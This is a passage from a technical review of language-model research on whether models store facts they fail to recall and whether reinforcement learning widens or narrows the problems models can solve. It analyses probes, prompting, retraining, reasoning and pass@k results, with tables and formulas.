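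On average, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the model never gave a right answer in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

These results may overstate what the models know. The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions, with the models' most probable answers as positive examples and answers sampled at high temperature as negative ones, so it may partly have learned to tell typical answers from odd ones. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as probes do. It also tests judging where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid, a task in which the text of a proposed answer contains no clues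 to whether it is correct. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Activations can therefore contain information that the output lacks, but showing this for ordinary questions requires a similar control for clues in the text.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A wrong answer like "BMW", which draws on a real association with "B58", should therefore be harder to detect than a random guess. Even an accurate probe shows only that the model represents right and wrong answers differently when it is given both.

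### Changing the prompt

Another approach is to ask for the same fact in an easier way. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave models the text of each fact's source article up to the answer. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, without reasoning, gave the answer in most of eight attempts, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed after it. They counted it as known only if the model also passed four questions without the article, two of which asked about the fact in reverse.

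Of the 13 models tested, the strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. Recall was lower for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% from unpopular ones, but it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages and 63.3% of those from unpopular ones. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for nearly every model, but no harder in multiple-choice form. The reversal curse may therefore come partly from difficulty producing the answer rather than from a missing link between the two names.

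The two definitions create part of the gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would fail at least one of the four 34% of the time. The article's text may also help a model infer an answer, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. The 95% figure is not a general estimate of how much models store, because Wikipedia mostly covers fairly prominent subjects. On Li's test of much more obscure facts, the strongest models answered only about a quarter of the hardest questions.

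A much smaller hint can also elicit the right answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the benefit depended on which token the models were given.

The right first token also narrows the possible answers, since only a few capitals begin with "N'". To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared right starts with wrong ones that named the same type of thing and to which the model had given equal probability. The models continued the right starts more confidently. When the models reasoned before answering, they also got most of the questions corrected by the hint right in some samples. Together, these results make stored knowledge the most likely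 explanation for many of the corrections, although the hint alone would not have shown this.

### Retraining briefly

If fine-tuning seems to have erased a set of facts, researchers can retrain the model on half of them and test it on the other half. If the model recalls the other half, those facts must have survived in the weights, because the retraining didn't include them.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether forgotten facts were erased, using biographies of invented people. After a model had learned to answer questions about 100,000 people, they trained it on 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Retraining the model at that point with one pass through half of the old questions restored nearly perfect accuracy on the other half. The same retraining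 after the model had finished training on the new people restored 96% accuracy. They call this kind of recoverable loss spurious forgetting.

Failure to recover a fact would be weaker evidence that it was erased, because a model may still store facts that later training can't extract. Allen-Zhu and Li's models that saw only one biography per person could recite the text, but no later training on questions enabled them to answer questions about the facts in it.

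A model can sometimes recover old facts without retraining on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, with separate lists of home towns and other details for each group. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details all came from the second group's lists. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, then partly recovered even though those people never reappeared in training, before slowly declining.

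To explain this, Palit and colleagues split the change in the model's scores for an old fact $a$ into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $z_a(t)$ denotes the scores for the possible next tokens after $t$ steps of fine-tuning, $c(t)$ is the average change over all old facts of the same kind, and $v_a(t)$ is the change specific to fact $a$. Early in fine-tuning, the model learns that the new answers all come from one list, which pushes its representations of everyone in the same direction. When Palit and colleagues subtracted $c(t)$, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The model therefore still stored the facts that seemed lost in the collapse, and only the slow decline was a real loss.

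The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each of the network's internal representations to a fixed size. When the representations share a large shift, rescaling shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has learned what distinguishes the new people from one another, training reduces the shift, and the old facts become readable again.

Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse when they taught OLMo 2 1B new facts. Recall of its old facts partly returned when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when they were about real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer. In both cases, removing the largest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning a real pretrained model can hide facts without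 erasing them, but it covers only one small model. The result also suggests that some of the interference Kaplan and colleagues measured after teaching models new facts may be reversible.

### Reinforcement learning for direct recall

If models fail to produce facts they have stored, rewarding right answers might help even when the questions require no reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models had to give a short answer without reasoning first. The researchers trained them using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as judged by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B.

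A model could do well on the test questions by learning their answers during training. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues searched for training questions similar to each test question, used Qwen2.5-72B to check whether any of them asked for the same fact, and removed the test questions that had a match. This reduced the test set for Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, from 3,610 questions to 3,300.

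The table shows percentage accuracy on the test questions. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts, chosen to be difficult. Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly samples answers from the current model and trains it on the correct ones.

| Training | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, PopQA | Llama, SimpleQA | Llama, Natural Questions | OLMo, Natural Questions | Qwen, Natural Questions |
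|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54 | 23.52 | 5.43 | 30.15 | 22.79 | 21.42 |
| SFT | 62.35 | 29.52 | 5.43 | 29.45 | 25.39 | 23.67 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 65.21 | 27.75 | 5.52 | 36.70 | 25.33 | 27.03 |
| DPO | 64.40 | 24.49 | 5.11 | 30.48 | 23.06 | 22.94 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.89 | 31.44 | 4.74 | 46.39 | 36.91 | 34.12 |

Reinforcement learning helped much more than the other methods on Natural Questions. The gain was about as large for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose accuracy rose from 34.64% to 49.61%. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the model before this training barely helped. Training on one set of questions also improved accuracy on the others, except SimpleQA.

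On SimpleQA, none of the methods made a meaningful difference. Yang and colleagues explain that the models almost never answered correctly, so they earned too few rewards to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained successfully on the other question sets didn't improve on SimpleQA either. The models probably lack many of these facts.

Yang and colleagues next looked at questions the models had originally got wrong. They had sampled 128 answers to each before training. The trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time when 9 to 16 of those samples were right, and about 84% of the time when at least 65 were. When none were right, it still answered 6% to 13% of the questions correctly.

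The trained models did about as well with one or two samples as the original models did with 16 or 32. Most of the gap between the trained and original models closed as the number of samples approached 256. This fits the reweighting view, since the original models could already produce most of the answers but gave them too little probability.

### Why the hardest questions taught the most

Yang and colleagues also trained models on equal-sized sets of easier and harder questions. Training only on questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples achieved 83% of the full gain, although these questions made up about 18% of the training data. Training on questions with 3 to 64 correct answers achieved 70%, and training on those with 65 or more achieved 31%.

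This is surprising, because a question that the model never answers correctly produces no update. But a model that gives no correct answer in 128 samples may still give one during training, which sampled five answers to each question in each of eight passes, or 40 in all. If the model had a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one correct answer in 40, even if it never improved. Each success makes the next more likely, and Yang and colleagues saw the average reward on these questions rise steadily from almost nothing.

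GRPO also gives rare successes more weight. If one answer out of five is right, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer has an advantage of 2. If four out of five are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.5. If the model succeeds 95% of the time, all five answers are right in 77% of groups, and those groups contribute nothing.

However, the reward could rise even if the model had not stored these facts, because rewarding a lucky guess makes that answer more likely and can teach the model a new fact. Rewarded guesses do not explain the improvement on other questions, since the answers to those questions were never rewarded.

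### Recall, selection or answer form

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes stored facts easier to reach. Some of the gain may instead come from the model learning to give answers in a form the judge accepts, or to choose better among plausible guesses.

Yang and colleagues' own check of the judge suggests that the form of an answer affects its grade. People graded 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, across two models and two question sets. The judge accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, while the people accepted 56 and 64, so the gain was 8 points by the human grades instead of 14. These samples are too small to estimate the real gain precisely, but they suggest that the judge wrongly rejected more answers from before training than from after. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the judge never accepted an answer that people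 rejected, but this does not rule out wrongful rejections.

The gain also depended on how the reward was calculated. When the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, Llama reached only 32.12% on Natural Questions. Yang and colleagues think this reward was too sparse, which is plausible. The result also counts against the idea that the model only had to learn the reference format, since an exact-match reward should teach that too.

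Better guessing is harder to rule out. The 6% to 13% success rate on questions with no previous right answers could come from stored facts, from answers that the original model gave 1% of the time, or from a better sense of which answers are likely. Yang and colleagues say that accessibility isn't meant to prove whether a model has stored a fact, but they still read these successes as a sign of suppressed knowledge. Asking the models about events from after their pretraining would be a useful control, because any improvement there could not come from recall.

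Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, offer better evidence that the facts were stored. They used only questions that Qwen3-8B-Instruct got wrong, and searched large text corpora for each question's subject and answer. They trained the model on questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, and tested it on questions whose subject and answer often did. The training and test questions also asked about different kinds of relation. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, and SFT raised it to 0.96%. The starting score was zero because they had selected questions the model missed three times, so an unchanged model might have scored slightly above zero on another attempt. The small gain from SFT suggests this effect was minor.

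The two groups disagree about what makes reinforcement learning effective. Yang and colleagues credit both fresh samples and the penalty on wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues found that training only on right answers worked almost as well, reaching 9.62% accuracy when the current model generated new answers for every batch, but only 2.40% when all the answers were generated before training. Yang and colleagues refreshed the answers less often in their rejection fine-tuning, which may explain why it did worse. In a study of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues also found that fresh samples mattered more than wrong answers.

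### Reasoning before recalling

Letting a model reason can also help it recall a fact, even when the question has only one step. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning improved pass@k for every model at up to 100 samples, and in some cases nearly doubled it at large $k$. With reasoning, the models therefore produced correct answers that they rarely or never produced without it, even over many samples.

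Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. When its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 26.2% accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Writing the phrase once helped less, and repeating it beyond about 2,000 tokens reduced accuracy.

The facts that the model recalled while reasoning also helped. It could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but gave the right name when it reasoned and listed the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt. With these facts, the model did much better than with filler text of similar length, even with reasoning switched off.

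Recalling related facts can also mislead a model when some of those facts are wrong. On the same test, reasoning that contained only correct facts led to the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was wrong. Harder questions explain some of this difference, but a smaller gap remained when comparing attempts at the same question.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the latest reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly retrieves stored facts, which fits Li's finding that reasoning did not help with the most obscure questions, where the facts are probably missing.

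Developers usually use mathematics and code to train models to reason, so the models' reasoning may not suit recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to reason before answering TriviaQA questions by rewarding correct answers. They scored the model by exact match and, more loosely, by whether its main answer contained the reference answer.

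| Test | Exact match before | Exact match after | Looser measure before | Looser measure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, the gain was 27 points by exact match but only 10 by the looser measure, so well over half of the apparent improvement came from the form of the answers. The remaining 10 points are still substantial, while SFT on the model's own successful reasoning gained less than 4. The trained model's reasoning was slightly longer but not clearly better, and it often reached the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt note that the most useful reasoning for recall may be whatever leads the model to the answer, whether or not it makes sense to a reader.

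### Comparing base and tuned models from the inside

None of these experiments directly shows how fine-tuning affects a base model's stored facts, because most of them start with models that are already fine-tuned. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

To find where the models process facts, Du and colleagues gave them pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They copied the activation at one layer and one word from the true statement into the false one, and measured how far this moved the model towards calling the false statement true. They repeated this for every layer and word to map where the activations affect the model's judgment. For Llama, the maps of the base and tuned models correlated above 0.97 on all seven sets of statements.

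They also copied activations between the base and tuned models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Fine-tuning apparently kept the old representations usable while adding new ones.

The base and tuned models also represented truth in similar ways. Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction for truthfulness in each model. A classifier built from the base model's direction identified true statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy in the instruction-tuned Llama, slightly better than the 94.7% with the tuned model's own direction. Adding or subtracting either direction was about equally effective at changing the tuned model's judgements.

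By contrast, removing the base model's refusal direction from the tuned Llama cut its refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 95%, while removing the tuned model's own refusal direction cut them to 1%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed how the model decides whether to answer much more than how it represents whether a statement is true.

Zhang and colleagues compared models' activations before and after post-training for reasoning. The activations stayed similar for statements such as "Code 57.95 refers to urinary catheter replacement" but changed for questions about the same codes. The researchers conclude that post-training mainly changes how a model processes questions and leaves its factual knowledge intact.

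However, all of these statements already contain the fact. Similar activations show that both models process a statement in much the same way, but not that both could complete it if half were removed. Du and colleagues also averaged their maps over many simple, mostly familiar facts, so a tuned model could have lost thousands of obscure ones without changing the maps. A stronger test would give a base model and its tuned version the same opening text for each obscure fact and check which endings only the base model can produce.

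## Whether reward training adds abilities or narrows them

Reinforcement learning with checked answers usually makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt. It has a less consistent effect on coverage, the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts. Coverage tends to shrink on tests the base model could already mostly solve, but it can grow a lot on tests where the base model almost always failed. In small experiments that control what a model learned beforehand, this training has also produced solutions that the starting model practically never found, mostly by combining steps it already knew.

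### The evidence that coverage narrows

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models, along with published versions of each trained using GRPO with a reward only for correct answers. They sampled both versions with the same prompts and settings, without worked examples.

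With one attempt per problem, the reward-trained models did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong AIME scores, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still fell behind as the number of attempts grew. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

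Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each on 10% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 0.10 and its pass@64 is above 0.99. If training raises the success rate on one problem to 95% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to about 0.48 and pass@64 falls to about 0.5. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern on Minerva, where training a 7-billion-parameter model increased both the number of problems it solved nearly every time and the number it never solved.

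With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts on 64% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The coding results showed the same crossover, and programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck.

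Yue and colleagues go further, arguing that the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and found that the base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as its own more typical ones. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only two AIME problems, and because an average over a long solution can hide one decisive step that the base model would be unlikely to take. If the base model gave one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token would raise the perplexity by less than 1%.

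Distillation is SFT on solutions written by a stronger model. In the same study, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. Training a model to reason therefore does not always narrow its coverage.

### The evidence that coverage widens

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that it does. According to the summary of that work in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), prolonged reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve even with extensive sampling.

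Another reply is that Yue and colleagues chose tests that leave little room to improve. In a post about their paper *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that the trained model loses its lead at large $k$ only on tasks where the base model already does well.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), a different group from the Zhang and Yue groups above, tested this idea in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on invented word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems from different ranges of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

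On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. Training on problems far too hard for the base model did not work, presumably because the model earned almost no rewards. Both sides could be right about the tasks they studied, although these models are tiny and can solve only one kind of problem.

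### Maths training tested on other tasks

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the question on larger models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, for 200 steps with 16 responses to each problem. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so only the Qwen runs started from a base model. For comparison, they fine-tuned both models on 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The table shows scores on some of their 18 tests.

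| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: maths RL | Qwen: SFT | Gemma: before | Gemma: maths RL | Gemma: SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
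| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |

Training on the same problems improved Qwen's planning and hurt its tool use, but had the opposite effects on Gemma. Success in mathematics was therefore a poor predictor of results in other areas. SFT caused wider losses than reinforcement learning, as in most earlier studies of forgetting, but it also gave Qwen the best science score.

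Some of these changes probably have little to do with ability. CoQA scores depend on how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, so a model can gain a lot by becoming less wordy. Two models scored exactly zero on HaluEval, which suggests that the grader couldn't parse their answers.

Cheng and colleagues measured coverage by sampling 1,024 responses to each problem in six tests. Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@1024. One Qwen model also trained on 5,000 programming problems.

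| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: maths RL | Qwen: maths and code RL | Gemma: before | Gemma: maths RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 / 97.8 | 87.1 / 96.6 | 88.1 / 95.8 | 81.3 / 94.8 | 82.7 / 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 / 90.0 | 33.5 / 83.3 | 44.4 / 86.7 | 24.4 / 80.0 | 27.8 / 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 / 76.7 | 24.0 / 83.3 | 31.2 / 90.0 | 18.1 / 66.7 | 20.5 / 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 / 63.1 | 25.8 / 63.7 | 31.6 / 60.5 | 23.3 / 55.7 | 21.2 / 54.9 |
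| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 / 100 | 46.0 / 97.5 | 45.4 / 98.5 | 39.0 / 97.0 | 38.6 / 97.5 |
| BoxNet (puzzles) | 3.8 / 34.0 | 9.9 / 51.0 | 11.2 / 67.0 | 9.1 / 16.0 | 7.3 / 30.0 |

Pass@1024 fell in 11 of the 18 comparisons with the starting model, mostly by small amounts. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a change of 6.7 points is two problems. Qwen's pass@1024 fell on the 2024 test and rose on the 2025 one. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so a model that varies its answers will choose the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts on nearly every question. Qwen's fall from 100% on that test probably means that it now gives the same wrong answer every time to a few questions.

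The gains on BoxNet are much larger. Qwen's coverage rose from 34.0% to 51.0% after maths training and to 67.0% with the programming problems added, although BoxNet was in neither training set. Gemma's coverage nearly doubled even though its pass@1 fell. Cheng and colleagues point out that this fits *ProRL*, which generally found substantial gains where initial coverage was low.

### How choosing between strategies changes coverage

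Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an answer has two stages. Given a problem $x$, the language model first picks a strategy $z$ from a fixed list, such as simplifying an equation or searching through every case, and then carries it out to reach an answer $y$:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Reinforcement learning makes a strategy more likely on the training problems where it works. Because the weights are shared, this also changes how often the model picks that strategy on a new problem $x'$:

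$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',\,x_i)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi_t$ is the model after $t$ steps, the $x_i$ are the training problems, and $c$ measures how similarly the model represents two problems. If training multiplies the odds of one strategy over another by 10,000 on a training problem, and a new problem has a similarity of 0.5 to it, training multiplies the odds on the new problem by 100.

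Suppose a model has only two strategies, and training multiplies its odds of picking the first over the second by 100 on two new problems. One problem needs the first strategy, which the base model picks once in 10,000 attempts. Training raises this to about 1%, so pass@1024 goes from about 10% to nearly 100%. The other problem needs the second strategy, which the base model picks 1% of the time. Training cuts this to about 1 in 10,000, so pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to about 10%. Coverage will widen on a test made up mostly of problems like the first and narrow on one made up mostly of problems like the second, although the model has learned no new strategy in either case.

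Cheng and colleagues prove a general version. If training suppresses every working strategy on at least 20% of a test's problems, and the base model's success rate was at least about 0.3% on at least 95% of the test's problems, pass@1024 must fall by more than 10 points. They also prove that pass@1024 must rise when the base model's successes are rare enough and training makes them common. The proofs assume that the model always carries out a working strategy correctly and that its internal representations of the training problems don't overlap. They also assume a fixed list of strategies, so they show that pass@1024 can change without new strategies but not whether real training creates any.

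In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned before reward training. They gave it arithmetic problems in which made-up symbols stood for the numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to do by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backwards. The researchers used SFT on short problems to teach the model one or both strategies, then trained it on longer problems with GRPO. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems.

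| Strategies taught by SFT | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had both strategies quickly learned which to use for each kind of problem. The backwards-only model got better at carrying out its strategy, going from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that required finding the starting number, but it stayed at about 12% on the rest. Neither single-strategy model learned the other strategy, although the models were small and the training run was short.

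Cheng and colleagues also looked for new strategies in Qwen's real solutions. They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from both the base model and the maths-trained model, and had another language model group the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question was 3.24 for the base model and 2.66 for the trained model. Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses, or 12.7%, used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. One programming task was to find places where two patterns occur close together. All 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, a much faster method.

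This does not show that the strategies were new to the model. A strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its responses will be missing from a set of 16 responses 44% of the time. If the base model used one strategy for 80% of its responses and four others for 5% each, 16 responses would contain 3.24 strategies on average, the same as Cheng and colleagues found. In a second set of 16 responses from the same model, about 9% would use strategies missing from the first set. Comparing two sets of base responses would show how much of the 12.7% is due to chance. In the binary-search example, training clearly changed how often the model used the method, but the base model must have known binary search, because it used the method on other questions.

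### Forgetting within a single run

Part of the narrowing may be an avoidable side effect of the reinforcement learning process. Shen, Milani and colleagues show in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (November 2026) that a model can lose abilities during a run even if its set of training problems never changes.

A rising average hides such losses, so they split it in two. For each question $q$, let $m(q,t)$ be the model's success rate at checkpoint $t$ and $m^*(q,t)$ its best success rate so far. Then

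$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[m(q,t)-m(q,0)]}_{\text{net gain}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[m^*(q,t)-m(q,0)]}_{\text{attained gain}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[m^*(q,t)-m(q,t)]}_{\text{unrecovered loss}}$$

If success on a question rises from 20% to 80% and then falls to 50%, the attained gain is 60 points, the unrecovered loss is 30 and the net gain is 30. Measurement noise makes the best checkpoint look better than it was, which inflates both the attained gain and the unrecovered loss. Comparisons between runs are therefore more reliable than the absolute values.

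Shen and colleagues suspected that the losses come from the changing mix of data. As the model improves, the answers it samples change, and so do the problems that drive the updates, because GRPO skips problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. To isolate this effect, they saved the successful answers from GRPO runs and used them for SFT on two fresh copies of the starting model, one with the answers in their original order and the other with the same answers shuffled.

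Training on the answers in their original order produced more unrecovered loss than training on them in shuffled order for all six combinations of model and task, and lower pass@64 for five. The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 3B on programming, where the original order gave an unrecovered loss of 12.4 points and a pass@64 of 71.2%, compared with 4.3 points and 77.6% when shuffled. Since the answers were identical, the order must have caused the difference. The experiment leaves out GRPO's updates, including its penalties on wrong answers, so it doesn't show how much of the forgetting in a real run comes from order.

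A developer can replay a model's old answers but can't shuffle answers it hasn't written yet. Shen and colleagues stored correct answers during GRPO and added a small SFT loss on them, favouring problems that had recently been hard for the model. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and task | Pass@1: standard | Pass@1: replay | Pass@64: standard | Pass@64: replay | Unrecovered loss: standard | Unrecovered loss: replay |
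|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, maths | 34.4 | 41.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 19.7 | 19.9 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | 60.5 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 77.9 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter-for-digit puzzles | 31.8 | 58.6 | 31.8 | 59.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

Replay raised pass@64 in all eight combinations tested and reduced unrecovered loss in seven. In mathematics and programming, it limited how far coverage fell below the starting model's, but attained gains were somewhat smaller. Replay did not reduce unrecovered loss on the puzzles because the standard run stalled within about 150 steps and had learned too little to lose much. Once the model in that run stopped producing right answers to a puzzle, it earned no reward there and had no way to relearn it. Replay kept those answers likely enough to be sampled again.

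A KL penalty was a less reliable remedy. Shen and colleagues found that it preserved most of the coverage in programming, where the starting model's coverage was already high, but left more losses unrecovered than replay did in mathematics. The penalty can only keep a model close to its starting abilities, whereas replay also protects what the model has learned since. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty to one of their runs, pass@1 barely changed but pass@128 was much lower.

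The effect of replay also depends on what is replayed. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on several reasoning tasks in turn. Later training lowered scores on earlier tasks by only 2.47 points on average. On one sequence of ten tasks, the final average was 49.9% without replay, 63.3% when the model wrote fresh answers to old problems, and 47.5% when it reused stored answers. The result for stored answers seems to conflict with the results of Shen and colleagues. One likely reason is that Luo and colleagues replaced fresh answers with stored ones, while Shen and colleagues added stored answers as a separate, lightly weighted loss. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning always improved the prediction of ordinary text but usually lowered reasoning accuracy and coverage.

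### What "new" can mean

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a new ability. Under one possible test, an ability is new only if the base model could never have produced the solution. Almost no ability passes this test, because the base model gives every possible response some probability.

A more useful test is whether the base model produces the solution often enough for anyone to find it. Abdulsalam and colleagues ran the clearest experiment of this kind, in which they knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. They trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for reducing a long string to the right single letter. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have taken more than that.

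The model could solve those problems only by taking shortcuts. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can replace "bae" with "a" in one step. No such step appeared in pretraining. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the reinforcement-trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Early in reinforcement training, the model mostly used single rules. Valid shortcuts became the most common kind of step only after about 12,500 iterations, so a short run could have missed them.

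Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers worked less well than GRPO. Some of those answers contained invalid steps but happened to end on the right letter, and the model learned to imitate the invalid steps too. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discouraged steps that appeared more often in failures.

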